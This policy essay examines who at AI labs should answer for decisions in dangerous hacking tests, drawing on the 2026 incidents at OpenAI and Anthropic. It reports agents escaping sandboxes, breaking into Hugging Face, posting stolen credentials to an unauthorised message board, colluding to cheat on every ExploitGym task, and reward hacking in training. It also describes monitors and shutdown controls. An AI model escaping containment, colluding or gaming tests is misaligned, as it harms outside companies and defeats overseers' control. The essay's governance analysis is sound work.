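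Doctors' fear of prosecution seems out of proportion to the risk. *Towards improved understandings of medical manslaughter* cites research that puts prosecutions of this kind at fewer than one a year. People apparently respond more to a memorable case than to the odds, so a regulator may benefit from punishing someone for a cover-up but would be hurt by punishing someone who came forward.

### Joe Sullivan and SolarWinds

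Security chiefs are probably the closest existing equivalent to the people who would answer for an AI test. Two American cases have shaped how they see their personal risk, and neither was brought just because hackers had got in.

Joe Sullivan was chief security officer at Uber. In 2016 hackers stole the personal details of 57 million customers and information on 600,000 drivers, while the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber's data security. Sullivan's team paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. Uber did not disclose the breach until late 2017, under a new chief executive.

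In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission's investigation and of concealing a felony. The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* reports that a judge gave him three years' probation. On appeal he argued that the government should have had to prove he had a duty to disclose the breach. The court rejected his appeal in March 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber’s Ex-Security Officer Can’t Shake Obstruction Conviction* (2025), and refused to rehear the case that November. He then petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court, whose docket, *Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner v. United States* (2026), shows that the justices were due to consider the petition at their conference of 25 June 2026.

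The case against Timothy Brown, the security chief of the software company SolarWinds, ended differently. Hackers had slipped malicious code into the company's product, and its customers discovered the attack in 2020. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sued the company and Brown in October 2023, alleging that they had misled investors about security weaknesses and the response to the attack (Winston & Strawn, *SEC and SolarWinds Litigation Dismissed Following Joint Stipulation*, 2025).

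In July 2024, a judge threw out most of the SEC's claims against SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown. Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO* explains that the main remaining claim concerned a misleading security statement, which the company published before the attack and Brown allegedly promoted. The SEC dropped the whole case on 20 November 2025 and cannot bring it again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the decision as an exercise of the agency's discretion, so a future SEC might still sue another security chief on similar grounds.

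About two-thirds of the 1,600 security chiefs surveyed by the security company Proofpoint in 2024 were worried about personal liability, slightly more than a year earlier. In another survey, published by the software company Splunk in 2025, roughly one in five security chiefs said they had been pressured not to report a compliance problem. A conviction like Sullivan's might help them resist that pressure, because they can tell their boss that they could go to prison for hiding something. But both surveys come from companies that sell to security chiefs, and neither measured whether respondents disclosed more or fewer breaches.

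### Errors, poor supervision and concealment

The authorities in these cases punished quite different things, and the evidence is much better for some cases than for others. People often cite them together as evidence that punishment leads people to hide their mistakes.

| What the authorities did | Main cases | What happened to reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Protected people who reported their own errors | Danish aviation | Reports of separation losses roughly tripled, and pilots' reports rose by more than 75% |
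| Punished or prosecuted people for errors | Dutch controllers, Vaught, Bawa-Garba | Dutch reports fell by half, according to Eurocontrol; good evidence of fear among nurses and doctors, but no measured fall |
| Punished a failure to supervise | TSB's chief information officer | No before-and-after count |
| Punished concealment | Sullivan; the Danish fine for not reporting | No count for security chiefs; in Denmark, the fine arrived together with immunity |

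The strongest evidence is for the difference between protecting and exposing people who report their own errors. The Danish and Dutch figures cover similar work at about the same time, and they move in the direction the economists' model predicts. Even here, the clinic study suggests that leniency needs to come with feedback.

Much less is known about how punishing a failure to supervise affects reporting. Edmondson's study suggests that a unit's manager strongly influences whether staff admit to mistakes, which gives some reason for concern. Managers who expect a penalty whenever their team reports something could easily discourage reports without giving an order. They would have less reason to do so if they instead had to show that staff read the logs and followed up each alert.

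The case for punishing concealment rests mostly on theory. Denmark provides the closest test, but its fine for failing to report may have worked partly because concealment was risky. When two aircraft come too close, the pilots and the controller must each report it. If the controller stays silent, a pilot may already have reported the event, and the controller gets immunity only by reporting it too. In an AI test, the other party may be a company that has not noticed the break-in and has no duty to report it.

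## Which people at an AI lab should answer for which decisions?

The senior managers regime, clinical trial rules and biosafety rules all make a named person responsible before the work begins, but they differ in the kind of person they name and the kind of fault they punish.

| | UK senior managers regime | Clinical trials (US) | Biosafety (US select agent rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named person | Senior managers, most of whom regulators approve in advance | The principal investigator at each site | The responsible official, whom the government approves |
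| What they answer for | One area of the firm | One trial | The institution's compliance with the containment and security rules |
| Standard of fault | The firm broke a rule in the manager's area, and the manager did not take reasonable steps | For disqualification, repeated or deliberate breaches, or false information | A breach of the rules can be enough for a fine |
| Sanction | Fine, or a ban from senior posts | Published warning letter or disqualification; prosecution for fraud | Fine for the person or the institution; the institution can lose its registration |
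| Duty to report | The manager tells regulators anything they would reasonably expect to hear | The investigator tells the sponsor about serious adverse events immediately, and the sponsor tells the FDA about some of them | The institution reports a theft, loss or release immediately and sends a full form within seven days |

If these rules applied to OpenAI's restart of 7 July, they would lead to three different people. A bank regulator would look for the executive whose area included testing or research security. The FDA would look for the test lead. A biosafety inspector would look for an official who had no part in the evaluation but had the authority to keep the evaluation shut down. AI labs already have executives and safety officers with some of these duties, at least on paper, but their published policies contain very little about test leads.

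### The posts that labs have now

Anthropic has the closest thing to a named accountable person. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces the post of responsible scaling officer back to the first version of the company's safety policy, which Anthropic published in 2023. In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the officer has six duties:

- propose changes to the policy
- approve decisions to develop or release a model, based on the company's risk assessments
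- review major contracts to see that they fit the policy
- oversee how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources
- receive and deal with reports that someone has broken the policy
- decide how the policy applies in unclear cases.

The officer and the chief executive also give final approval to the risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. They must then share their decisions with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. Staff who want to report a breach can go to the officer or to an executive who doesn't work for the officer. Complaints about the officer go to a board member.

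The six listed duties don't include starting, checking or restarting a test. The policy describes the list as incomplete, so the officer may do more in practice, but an investigator couldn't use the list to find out who should have checked Irregular's sandbox. The officer also doesn't have to be independent of the research. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer, so he had to judge the risks of work he was helping to lead.

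OpenAI relies more on committees. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. "OpenAI Leadership" can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The advisers therefore can't impose the safeguards they think necessary, and the group that can overrule them has no named members.

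OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, assigns responsibility for managing risk to companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's SB 53, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's directors oversee the risks for EU purposes. A later list of people who may propose changes to the document includes the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness and the chief information security officer.

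OpenAI's post of head of preparedness may no longer exist in the form the company advertised in late 2025, although its holder might have seemed the natural person to answer for dangerous tests. *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported Sam Altman's warning that the job would be "stressful." The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* counts preparedness as the third safety structure that OpenAI has taken apart, after its superalignment and AGI readiness teams. In July the company folded safety work back into research and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left, as CTech, an Israeli business news site, also reports. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was also rewriting its preparedness framework.

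OpenAI can abolish a safety post without telling any outsider who took over the work. Young companies reorganise often, and a new structure may turn out to be better, but a bank that abolished a senior manager's post would have to reassign the duties and update the documents its regulators hold.

The other large American labs' policies were even vaguer in 2025. Google DeepMind referred serious findings to internal councils, and Meta left release decisions to unnamed senior decision-makers. Elon Musk's company xAI planned to assign a risk owner to each major risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. Banks assign responsibilities in a similar way, but xAI did not publish the owners' names or say what would happen to an owner who did the job badly.

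No lab seems to have attached a personal penalty to any of these posts. Anthropic promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" when a report of a breach turns out to be true, which may or may not include disciplining someone. The posts add little to the accountability that already exists, since anyone in them can lose their job or bonus, and senior officers of Delaware companies have a legal duty of oversight.

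### OpenAI's new rules for stopping a run

Since July, OpenAI has adopted a rule for when staff aren't sure whether an alarm is real. Its monitoring software tracks what models write and do, and is meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI says it expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Whoever is paged can also end the experiment immediately.

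On 27 June the test continued because nobody made a strong enough case for stopping it. Under the new rule, a test stops unless somebody can make the case for continuing. This should protect junior staff, because a responder who pauses an expensive run is doing what the company asked and shouldn't have to defend the cost.

The alert of 27 June was accurate, but a tired responder could have called it a false positive because it came from a hacking test. To address this, OpenAI plans to list behaviours that staff must escalate. The list should include attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which the agents had done by 27 June.

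Half an hour can also be too long. At 04:38 on 11 July, an agent got one of Hugging Face's servers to reveal its internal configuration. By 05:04, Hugging Face's credentials were on the agents' message board. A responder paged at 04:38 could have followed the rule and still been too late. OpenAI believes its current monitors would have paged someone more than a day earlier, so a half-hour delay might not have mattered in this case. It is also building tools to end a test when nobody answers the page, and it eventually aims for fully automatic shutdown in severe cases (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

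OpenAI has also promised to write down decision rights for pausing or ending activity, isolating systems, notifying affected outsiders and approving a restart. In August this was still unfinished. OpenAI said it would specify more clearly which teams must take part, but it did not promise to name anyone. Clearer team roles would be an improvement on June, but could still leave three teams each waiting for another to act.

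OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a blog post published the same day that they "should have." With the stronger wording, OpenAI conceded that somebody fell short, so it is reasonable to ask whose job it was.

### Four questions for choosing an accountable person

A lab free to name whomever it liked might pick someone junior enough to lose. To guard against that, anyone choosing an accountable person for a decision could ask four questions about each candidate:

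1. Does this person make the decision, or have the authority to overrule whoever does?
2. Can they get the facts that ought to affect it?
3. Can they obtain the staff, money and time needed to do it properly?
4. Can they stop the test without asking anyone's permission?

The question about facts covers what a person could find out by asking. If it covered only what they already knew, managers would be safer if they didn't read reports. Parliament complained about this behaviour in bankers after 2008. The question about resources protects people like the chef whose employer wouldn't pay to repair the cold-room alarm. The power to stop a test needs its own question because the person who approved the test may be asleep or on a plane when it goes wrong.

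The person who answers for a decision has to explain it, but whether they did anything wrong depends on whether they took reasonable steps.

Labs publish so little about their internal powers that the answers in this table are partly guesses about a typical company.

| Candidate | Authority | Facts | Resources | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Over schedules, budgets and releases | Mostly what others choose to pass on | Yes | Yes, but seldom there in time |
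| Head of research | Over which models to train and test | Good on plans, patchy on single runs | Large share of staff and computing power | Yes |
| Test lead | Over the design of one test | Best on the test, weak on shared systems | Few | Over that test, if the lab allows it |
| Owner of the sandbox | Over network access and containment | Best on containment | Can change settings, but may need money for a separate network | Can cut the connection |
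| On-call responder | None over design or restart | The alert and the logs, often without the history | None beyond the shift | Yes at OpenAI, for severe alerts |
| Independent safety officer | Only what the lab grants in writing | Depends on what researchers report | Depends on the officer's budget | Only if the lab grants it in writing |
| Outside evaluator | Over the environment it builds | Good on the environment, weaker on the model | Its own | Over tests on its own machines |

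No candidate does well on all four for every decision. That is a good reason to name who answers for each decision, as a bank does for each area of its business, instead of looking for one person to answer for everything that happens in a test.

### The chief executive and the head of research

The case for holding the person at the top accountable is that they set schedules and staffing. After its incident, OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold and moved staff to security and safety work. Anthropic had reassigned roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in a drive that began in April, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A test lead can't order anything on that scale. Anthropic also admits that this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms, and only someone senior could explain why.

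Governance Intelligence, a publication for company secretaries and boards, argues that questions such as who authorises the removal of safeguards now belong with the board. It quotes Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam: "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards." Cools was objecting to the idea of a rogue AI, which he thinks draws attention away from the people who set up the test.

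But a chief executive can't follow every test run. If OpenAI's employees are right that other executives make many of its security decisions, a rule that automatically held Altman responsible would miss the people who make the day-to-day decisions. It would still be fair to require Altman to explain how he delegated the work, whether he funded it, and what he did about any warnings he received.

The head of research usually decides which experimental models to test and how urgently, and can move computing power and staff to make a test safer. They are well placed to answer for switching off safeguards because they know why the test needs it. But they also have the most to gain from a quick result, which makes them a poor choice to decide alone that a failed test can start again.

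### The test lead

Small details of a test can matter a great deal, and nobody senior will read them. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that a task can be solved before they run it, because agents facing an impossible task often look for a workaround. It also wants prompts to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which remains useful even if someone has left a connection open. "You do not have internet access" would then be false, and the model may start to doubt what else is real. Of the people who might answer for such details, only the test lead is likely to notice this difference in wording.

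Drug regulators take this view of their own field, and so did the American officials who wrote July's policy on dangerous biological research.

The weakness of the position is that a test lead may depend on systems that other people run. OpenAI's agents escaped through a package server that many research projects shared. A lead who wrote a perfect prompt and chose only solvable tasks would still have had no control over that server. If only the lead were named, the lab could blame them for a failure in somebody else's system and would have less reason to fix it. The lead should answer for the test's design and for stopping the test when a written limit is crossed, and other people should answer for the equipment.

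### An independent safety officer

An officer outside the research team loses little when a test is late. That is the main reason biosafety rules have committees and responsible officials, and Anthropic's scaling officer partly reflects the same idea. Anthropic goes further in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, where it says it has committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access than outside testers usually get. By 15 December, it plans to publish a proposal on how governments could support these evaluators, including who should pay them and how to protect their independence.

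An independent investigator needs a lot of access after an incident. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. METR was writing about finding the causes of a model's behaviour, but an investigator trying to establish who decided what would need the interviews even more, because a transcript shows what an agent did but may not record the meeting where someone approved the restart.

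Before an incident, the officer, like a biosafety committee, depends on researchers to report problems. If the officer had to approve every test, researchers might also be less careful because they assumed the officer had checked. It would be better to require the officer's approval only for a few important decisions, such as restarting after an incident or deliberately giving a test internet access.

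### The company alone

Some proposals would hold only companies liable. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make the largest AI developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm that their models cause, so victims wouldn't have to prove a defect. A company couldn't defend itself by arguing that a model had acted on its own. A proposal in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, would make the leading firms jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them couldn't afford to pay for.

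There are good reasons to hold the company responsible. It has the money, it profits from the model, and it can't avoid responsibility by firing an engineer. Victims also don't have to find out which of several hundred employees made the mistake. However, both proposals concern catastrophes, and the 2026 break-ins were far smaller. Neither proposal would give anyone at a lab a new reason to worry about a test that went wrong on the scale of July's.

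*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) is mainly about making it possible to find out what happened. It argues that labs reveal too little about their safety measures, testing procedures and governance for anyone to check their claims or establish liability, and it proposes a system of safety documentation that draws on nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare. Better documentation would help an investigator whether the company or an individual had to answer for the incident.

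The legislative proposals closest to a senior managers regime are the early draft of New York's RAISE Act, which would have required companies to designate senior personnel, and California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would also have required a company's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a statement of compliance every year. Both would have made named people responsible for a whole safety programme. If anyone has published a detailed plan for applying the British regime to AI testing, covering who may start, stop or restart a test, it has attracted little attention.

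Company liability is compatible with naming individuals. The argument for holding only the company liable is strongest against fining individuals, and much weaker against requiring them to explain their decisions.

### Who should answer for each decision

The table below assigns each of the seven decisions in an AI test to the candidate who does best on the four questions. The last column lists what that person should be able to show if something goes wrong.

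| Decision | Accountable person | What they should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the test | Test lead | The tasks can be solved, the prompt sets clear limits, and there was a reason for the amount of reasoning allowed |
| Removal of safeguards | Head of research | Why the test needed it, and which other protections took their place |
| Containment check | Owner of the sandbox | Someone tried to break out before the test began, and again after each change |
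| Monitoring | The executive who sets security priorities, often the chief information security officer | Which tests had monitoring, why others didn't, and what happened to warnings from staff |
| Response to an alert | Head of incident response | Responders had the history of earlier alerts and clear power to stop the run |
| Restart | Independent safety officer | The cause, what was still unknown, and which teams the officer had asked |
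| Disclosure | Chief executive | When the company knew, and whom it told |

The decision to restart a test is the hardest to assign. The head of research has more authority and probably knows more, but also wants the results. On 7 July, an officer who didn't need the ExploitGym scores would have had more reason to ask whether agents could find another way through the rebuilt server. The officer might still have approved the restart, since the weakness that agents used next was previously unknown. But the officer would have had to write down why they thought the server was safe, and that might have prompted somebody to mention the message board.

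The table does not include the on-call responder, although this is the person most likely to take the blame. A responder should have the power to stop a run and a duty to follow the 30-minute rule. The head of incident response decides how many people are on shift, what they can see and how they hear about last month's alerts, and so should answer for the quality of the responder's decisions. A responder who ignored a clear rule would still have to explain that.

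Decisions about money may move accountability for monitoring upwards. If a security chief asks for reasoning monitors on every hacking test and the chief executive refuses because of a launch date, the chief executive has made the decision and should answer for it. The request needs to be in writing, or the security chief will find it hard to prove.

Smaller labs may have to give several of these jobs to one person, but the same person should not both request a restart and approve it. If a lab has named nobody for a decision, that decision should fall to the chief executive. This gives at least one powerful person a reason to look for decisions that nobody has been assigned.

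### Knowledge split between teams

People can answer the four questions only if they can get the facts, but OpenAI's leaders handled the July compromise without knowing about the message board that other staff had seen in May and June. It would be harsh to punish those leaders if nobody had told them, but excusing everyone would reward the company for keeping its teams apart.

A more useful approach is to make someone responsible for combining what different teams have seen, and to have each person answer for the steps they control. The head of incident response could keep one log of odd behaviour from every team, and the officer approving a restart could have to search it and ask each team directly. A team that didn't tell the officer about relevant behaviour when asked would have to explain why, but if the officer never asked, the failure would be the officer's.

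A lab with several ways to report a problem needs someone to read all the reports. Anthropic describes three ways in its Transparency Hub: an emergency alert system, a general forum for concerns and an anonymous channel for breaches of its safety policy. It's good that employees can choose whichever feels safest, but three people might report the same behaviour in three places.

By January 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for problems. Such a search could have connected a note from May with an alert in June. But the company also intends to look for worrying behaviour by its employees, and staff who know this may write less down.

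### A cause that moves from operations to training

In July, Anthropic blamed its incidents mainly on a mistake in setting up the tests. By the end of August, it suspected that its training had also contributed. Models learn partly by practising on tasks in what the company calls environments, and some of these had flaws that rewarded cheating. By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. It froze changes for about a month in April and found problems in more than 10% of those in use. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

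The people who review training environments could also be accountable, because a reviewer who approved a bad environment in March might have contributed to a break-in months later, although the link is hard to establish. Anthropic tested the general idea by training a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. That model broke out of simulated sandboxes and attacked simulated companies. Anthropic's public models didn't behave nearly as badly in the same simulations, so the experiment shows that enough cheating in training can produce this behaviour, but not that any particular reviewer's decision caused any particular incident.

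Assigning accountability by decision works better here than assigning it by cause. The sandbox's owner has to explain the open connection even if training also played a part, because sealing the sandbox was their job. When another cause is found, more people have to answer, but everyone already accountable remains so. Anthropic already has environment owners, and during the freeze it asked them to test and fix what they had built. The more important question is why the company built environments faster than it could check them. The head of research should answer that, because they could have slowed production down and a reviewer with too many flags to read could not.

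### A duty shared with a supplier

Anthropic and Irregular each seem to have misunderstood what the other was doing about the internet connection. Each firm needs its own accountable person, because neither can give orders to the other's staff. Irregular's person would answer for building the sandbox as agreed and testing it, and Anthropic's for asking to see the test results before handing over a model with its safeguards off. Carlos Abarca had a job much like the Anthropic person's when he was at TSB, and he paid a fine for failing at it.

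Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices. The sandbox should normally have no internet access. Before a test, the partner should have the model itself try to escape, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. During the test, a monitor should end any run that goes outside its limits. These precautions would probably have caught the open connection. But Anthropic didn't say who should make the crucial check. It wrote only that the configuration "should be verified before every evaluation begins", so the same misunderstanding could happen again.

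Ordinary supplier contracts may not fill the gap. Anthropic requires security audits and certifications from vendors that hold its data or infrastructure, but an evaluator that connects to the model over the internet and runs the test on its own machines may hold neither. The contract for a dangerous test should therefore name both people and list the checks each will make.

A government evaluator is a slightly different case. AISI chose to allow internet access, so somebody at AISI should answer for that choice. The lab still decides whether to hand over an unprotected model, and it could refuse until it knew who at AISI would be accountable.

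### Tests too large for anyone to review

According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, they had worked out a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task. No test lead, even one formally named as responsible, could have read the messages as they appeared, let alone the reasoning behind them.

A person can still answer for the rules and software that do the reading. Anthropic's new classifier, for example, is meant to block an escape attempt before the command runs, end the task and alert a human. Somebody decides which tests it covers and how sensitive it is, and can measure how well it works by planting fake escape attempts. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains a real attempt and the classifier catches 95% of them. In 100,000 runs, it would miss five of 100 attempts. Those misses wouldn't prove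 that the person responsible had been careless, but they would have much more to explain if they had never measured the miss rate, or had known about it and relied on the classifier alone.

Assigning responsibility gets harder when AI agents also design and launch the tests. Someone would need to give those agents a standing permission that limits which models they can test, for how long and with what network access. That person would answer for any test within the limits, even one they didn't know about, much as the investigator in a clinical trial answers for the blood samples a nurse takes. If an agent launched a test outside the limits, the owner of the system that should have blocked it would have to explain why it didn't.

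A lab risks naming someone who has no real control. A manager who signs a permission covering a million runs, with no budget for monitoring and no working way to stop them, fails three of the four questions. The lab's only honest options are either to give the manager those powers or to run fewer tests until somebody can supervise them.

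## How could the rules hold people to account and still get incidents reported?

Even if the rules name the right people, a badly written penalty could give them a reason to keep quiet. The most workable rule would probably punish concealment heavily, and punish ignored warnings and missing controls only if the person failed to take reasonable steps. The company would bear the cost of the incident itself. Someone who promptly reported an honest mistake would keep their job and their bonus. Most of these ideas already exist in other fields, but few are part of AI law.

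### What to penalise

| Ground for a penalty | Who is most exposed | Main danger of the rule | Suggested standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | Test lead | Fewer tests, and less searching of old logs | No personal penalty; the company pays |
| A missing control | Sandbox owner or security chief | Box-ticking | Reasonable steps |
| An ignored warning | Senior managers | Staff stop writing warnings, or write far too many | Reasonable steps, with a duty to reply |
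| Concealment | Anyone who knew | Investigators mistake confusion for deceit | Proof that the person knew |

Strict liability, which needs no proof of fault, makes sense for a company but not for a test lead. OpenAI's agents reached the internet in July through a flaw in the package server that nobody had known about. In the Anthropic cases, the connection was open. Strict liability would treat the test leads alike in all these cases, although people could easily have checked for the open connection but not for the unknown flaw.

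A regulator or board can penalise a missing control before anything goes wrong. For instance, it can check on an ordinary day whether staff can stop a run. The usual objection is that managers will sign a form and move on, as TSB's executives did with their near-identical statements. Labs could reduce this problem by asking for a trial result instead of a signature. "The monitor ended the run 40 seconds after a planted escape attempt" is harder to copy from last month's form than "I am satisfied with the monitoring." Someone outside the team should choose the trial, because the team may pick an easy one.

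Penalties for ignored warnings could lead staff to protect themselves by sending a warning about everything, and a busy executive might miss the one that mattered. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) dates internal concerns about OpenAI's security practices to before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, so the company's executives may have had many warnings to sort through. A lab could let staff mark a warning as formal, which would oblige a named manager to reply within a week with a decision and a reason.

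Outsiders should be able to use the same procedure. Business Standard reports that security researchers who found a way to read OpenAI employees' internal messages told the Times that the company at first disregarded them. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company acts on such reports immediately, according to 杨. A dated written reply to each report would help settle disputes like this one.

Concealment deserves the heaviest penalty because it stops victims from protecting themselves. It would include deleting a log, leaving a known break-in out of a report or telling a colleague not to write something down, but not failing to realise what had happened. For example, OpenAI apparently didn't know that its own agents were the intruders when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. An employee who found the stolen credentials on 20 July and didn't report them until after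 a product launch would be guilty of concealment.

Even a lenient rule might lead labs to test less. After July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and did not automatically clear even lower-risk hacking tests to restart. Anthropic reported that it had paused its external hacking tests and resumed them by the end of August. These pauses followed real failures and were probably wise, but a nervous manager could make one permanent. To prevent that, a rule could bar a lab from releasing a model before running certain dangerous tests, and require a named person to explain any test the lab skipped.

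### A safe harbour for prompt reports

A safe harbour reduces or removes the penalty for a person who reports promptly. The US Environmental Protection Agency has offered one to companies since the 1990s. A company that finds its own violation through a regular audit, discloses it within 21 days and fixes it quickly can avoid the punitive part of the fine. The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule. If the company found the violation by chance, the punitive part is normally reduced by 75%.

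AI labs could copy the extra reward for finding a problem through an audit. Without that reward, a test lead has little reason to read old transcripts. A lead who finds a break-in during a scheduled search should get full protection, and one who skips the search should get less.

The 21-day deadline is much too long for an AI test. Only 14 days passed between the alert of 27 June and the start of the break-in at Hugging Face. A better deadline for individuals would be 24 hours after they suspect, or are told, that a model has crossed a limit. They could meet it by sending a three-line message to an internal safety officer. The company might then have 72 hours to warn anyone whose systems the model had entered. Anthropic roughly met that standard when it identified its first three incidents on Friday 24 July and sent notices the following Monday.

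The deadline for reporting an incident has to run from when it is discovered, not from when it happens. Anthropic's staff didn't find January's break-in until August. A deadline counted from January would have passed by then, so they would have had nothing to gain by reporting it.

A safe harbour should also cover honest errors in the first report. In its July account, Anthropic missed an incident and misjudged the cause, and it later explained that wanting to disclose quickly had limited its early analysis. If people lost protection whenever their first report contained a mistake, lawyers would tell them not to report until they were certain.

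Some people should not get this protection. The main exclusions could be for anyone who:

- knowingly broke a written limit on the test
- deleted, altered or withheld evidence, or asked someone else to
- unreasonably rejected a formal warning about the same danger
- failed to make a repair they had promised after an earlier incident.

Other systems also withhold protection when the harm is serious. American pilots lose their waiver if there was an accident, and the environmental policy doesn't cover violations that caused serious harm. This exclusion would probably be a mistake for AI tests. If an agent has disabled a hospital's computers, the first person to realise it should phone the hospital at once, without wondering whether the damage is serious enough to void their protection. The company could still owe damages even if that person is protected.

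A lab could adopt most of this now as internal policy, but it can't stop a prosecutor or regulator from acting against its staff. Only a legal safe harbour could do that, and it works best alongside a legal duty to report incidents. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face's chief executive wants AI companies to be forced to disclose hacks by their agents. The AI Kill Switch Act would not create this duty, because it excludes events during tests.

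### Anthropic's blameless review and the question of discipline

Anthropic was fairly candid after announcing its blameless approach to repairs. In its August post, it admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When it found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed warnings about training environments, it began tightening the criteria for dismissing them. This blameless response is sensible because reviewers working with vague criteria will make mistakes even if they fear losing their jobs.

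But Anthropic's approach leaves open Casar's question of who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. A blameless review could disclose which position had that duty, or that none did, without naming or punishing anyone.

Discipline should be separate from the incident review and run by different people. The review team would collect frank accounts from staff and could not pass them on. If there were signs that someone had hidden something or ignored a warning, a second team would investigate using logs, emails and approval records. It could still build a case against someone who had lied, but could not use what that person had told the review team.

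American crash investigators have a similar protection. The National Transportation Safety Board examines what both people and machines did, and federal law bars claimants from using its reports as evidence in suits for damages. An AI lab can't promise its staff as much, because a court could order it to hand over interview notes. OpenAI retained outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers. Companies often use this arrangement to keep findings confidential in lawsuits. It may help staff speak freely, but it also makes it easier for a company to withhold embarrassing findings.

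### What METR and Redwood Research investigated

The outside investigation of OpenAI's incident covered the models' behaviour, not staff decisions. Wijk and colleagues agreed with the company on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the ExploitGym benchmark contributed.

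Two of the questions come close to covering human choices, because people wrote the prompts and selected the benchmark, but the investigators did not ask who made those choices or why. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. The agreed period, 26 June to 13 July, included the on-call decision and the restart, but almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later.

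The three researchers took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. They also disclosed that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in. They wrote that these concerns affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. Investigators who need a lab's invitation are poorly placed to decide whether an executive was at fault. A body with legal powers, or at least a committee of independent directors, should decide that.

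Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks at first, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs. Interviews could reveal who was meant to check the internet connection. However, a tester who had skipped a check would also want protection from discipline, which permission to share confidential information does not provide.

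METR also wants fuller access in future investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes proposals to search training data for similar incidents and to remove parts of the data to see how the model's behaviour changes. These experiments could explain why a model attacked a company, but not why someone at the lab let the test run.

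Redactions matter more when a report examines a person's decisions, because they can shift blame. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could tell readers about the redactions and identify which conclusions they affected. Investigators of human decisions would need the same right. Otherwise, a company could remove an executive's email as confidential and leave the blame with whoever remained in the report.

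### Protection for people who report others

A safe harbour protects people who report their own mistakes, whereas whistleblower laws mostly protect people from retaliation for reporting someone else's. Whistleblower laws also cover AI testing unevenly.

California's SB 53 protects employees who report safety concerns if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Many testing staff should qualify, but a contractor or an employee of an outside evaluator such as Irregular probably would not. The employee must reasonably believe either that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A leaky sandbox might not meet that test, but a developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework would, because that breaks SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal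 reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. A separate state law protects employees more generally when they report suspected lawbreaking.

SB 53 protects reports to the state's Attorney General, to federal authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. It might have protected the two OpenAI employees for emailing executives about monitoring, if their jobs and the emails' content qualified, but it would not have protected them for speaking to the Times.

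The EU's Whistleblower Directive is wider, covering contractors, suppliers' staff and former workers, and protecting some public disclosures if official channels have failed. It has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. If the Act exempts a test, there may be no breach to report, but the directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe there was one. It also covers breaches of EU rules on data protection and network security, which could apply to a break-in even if the AI Act exempts the test.

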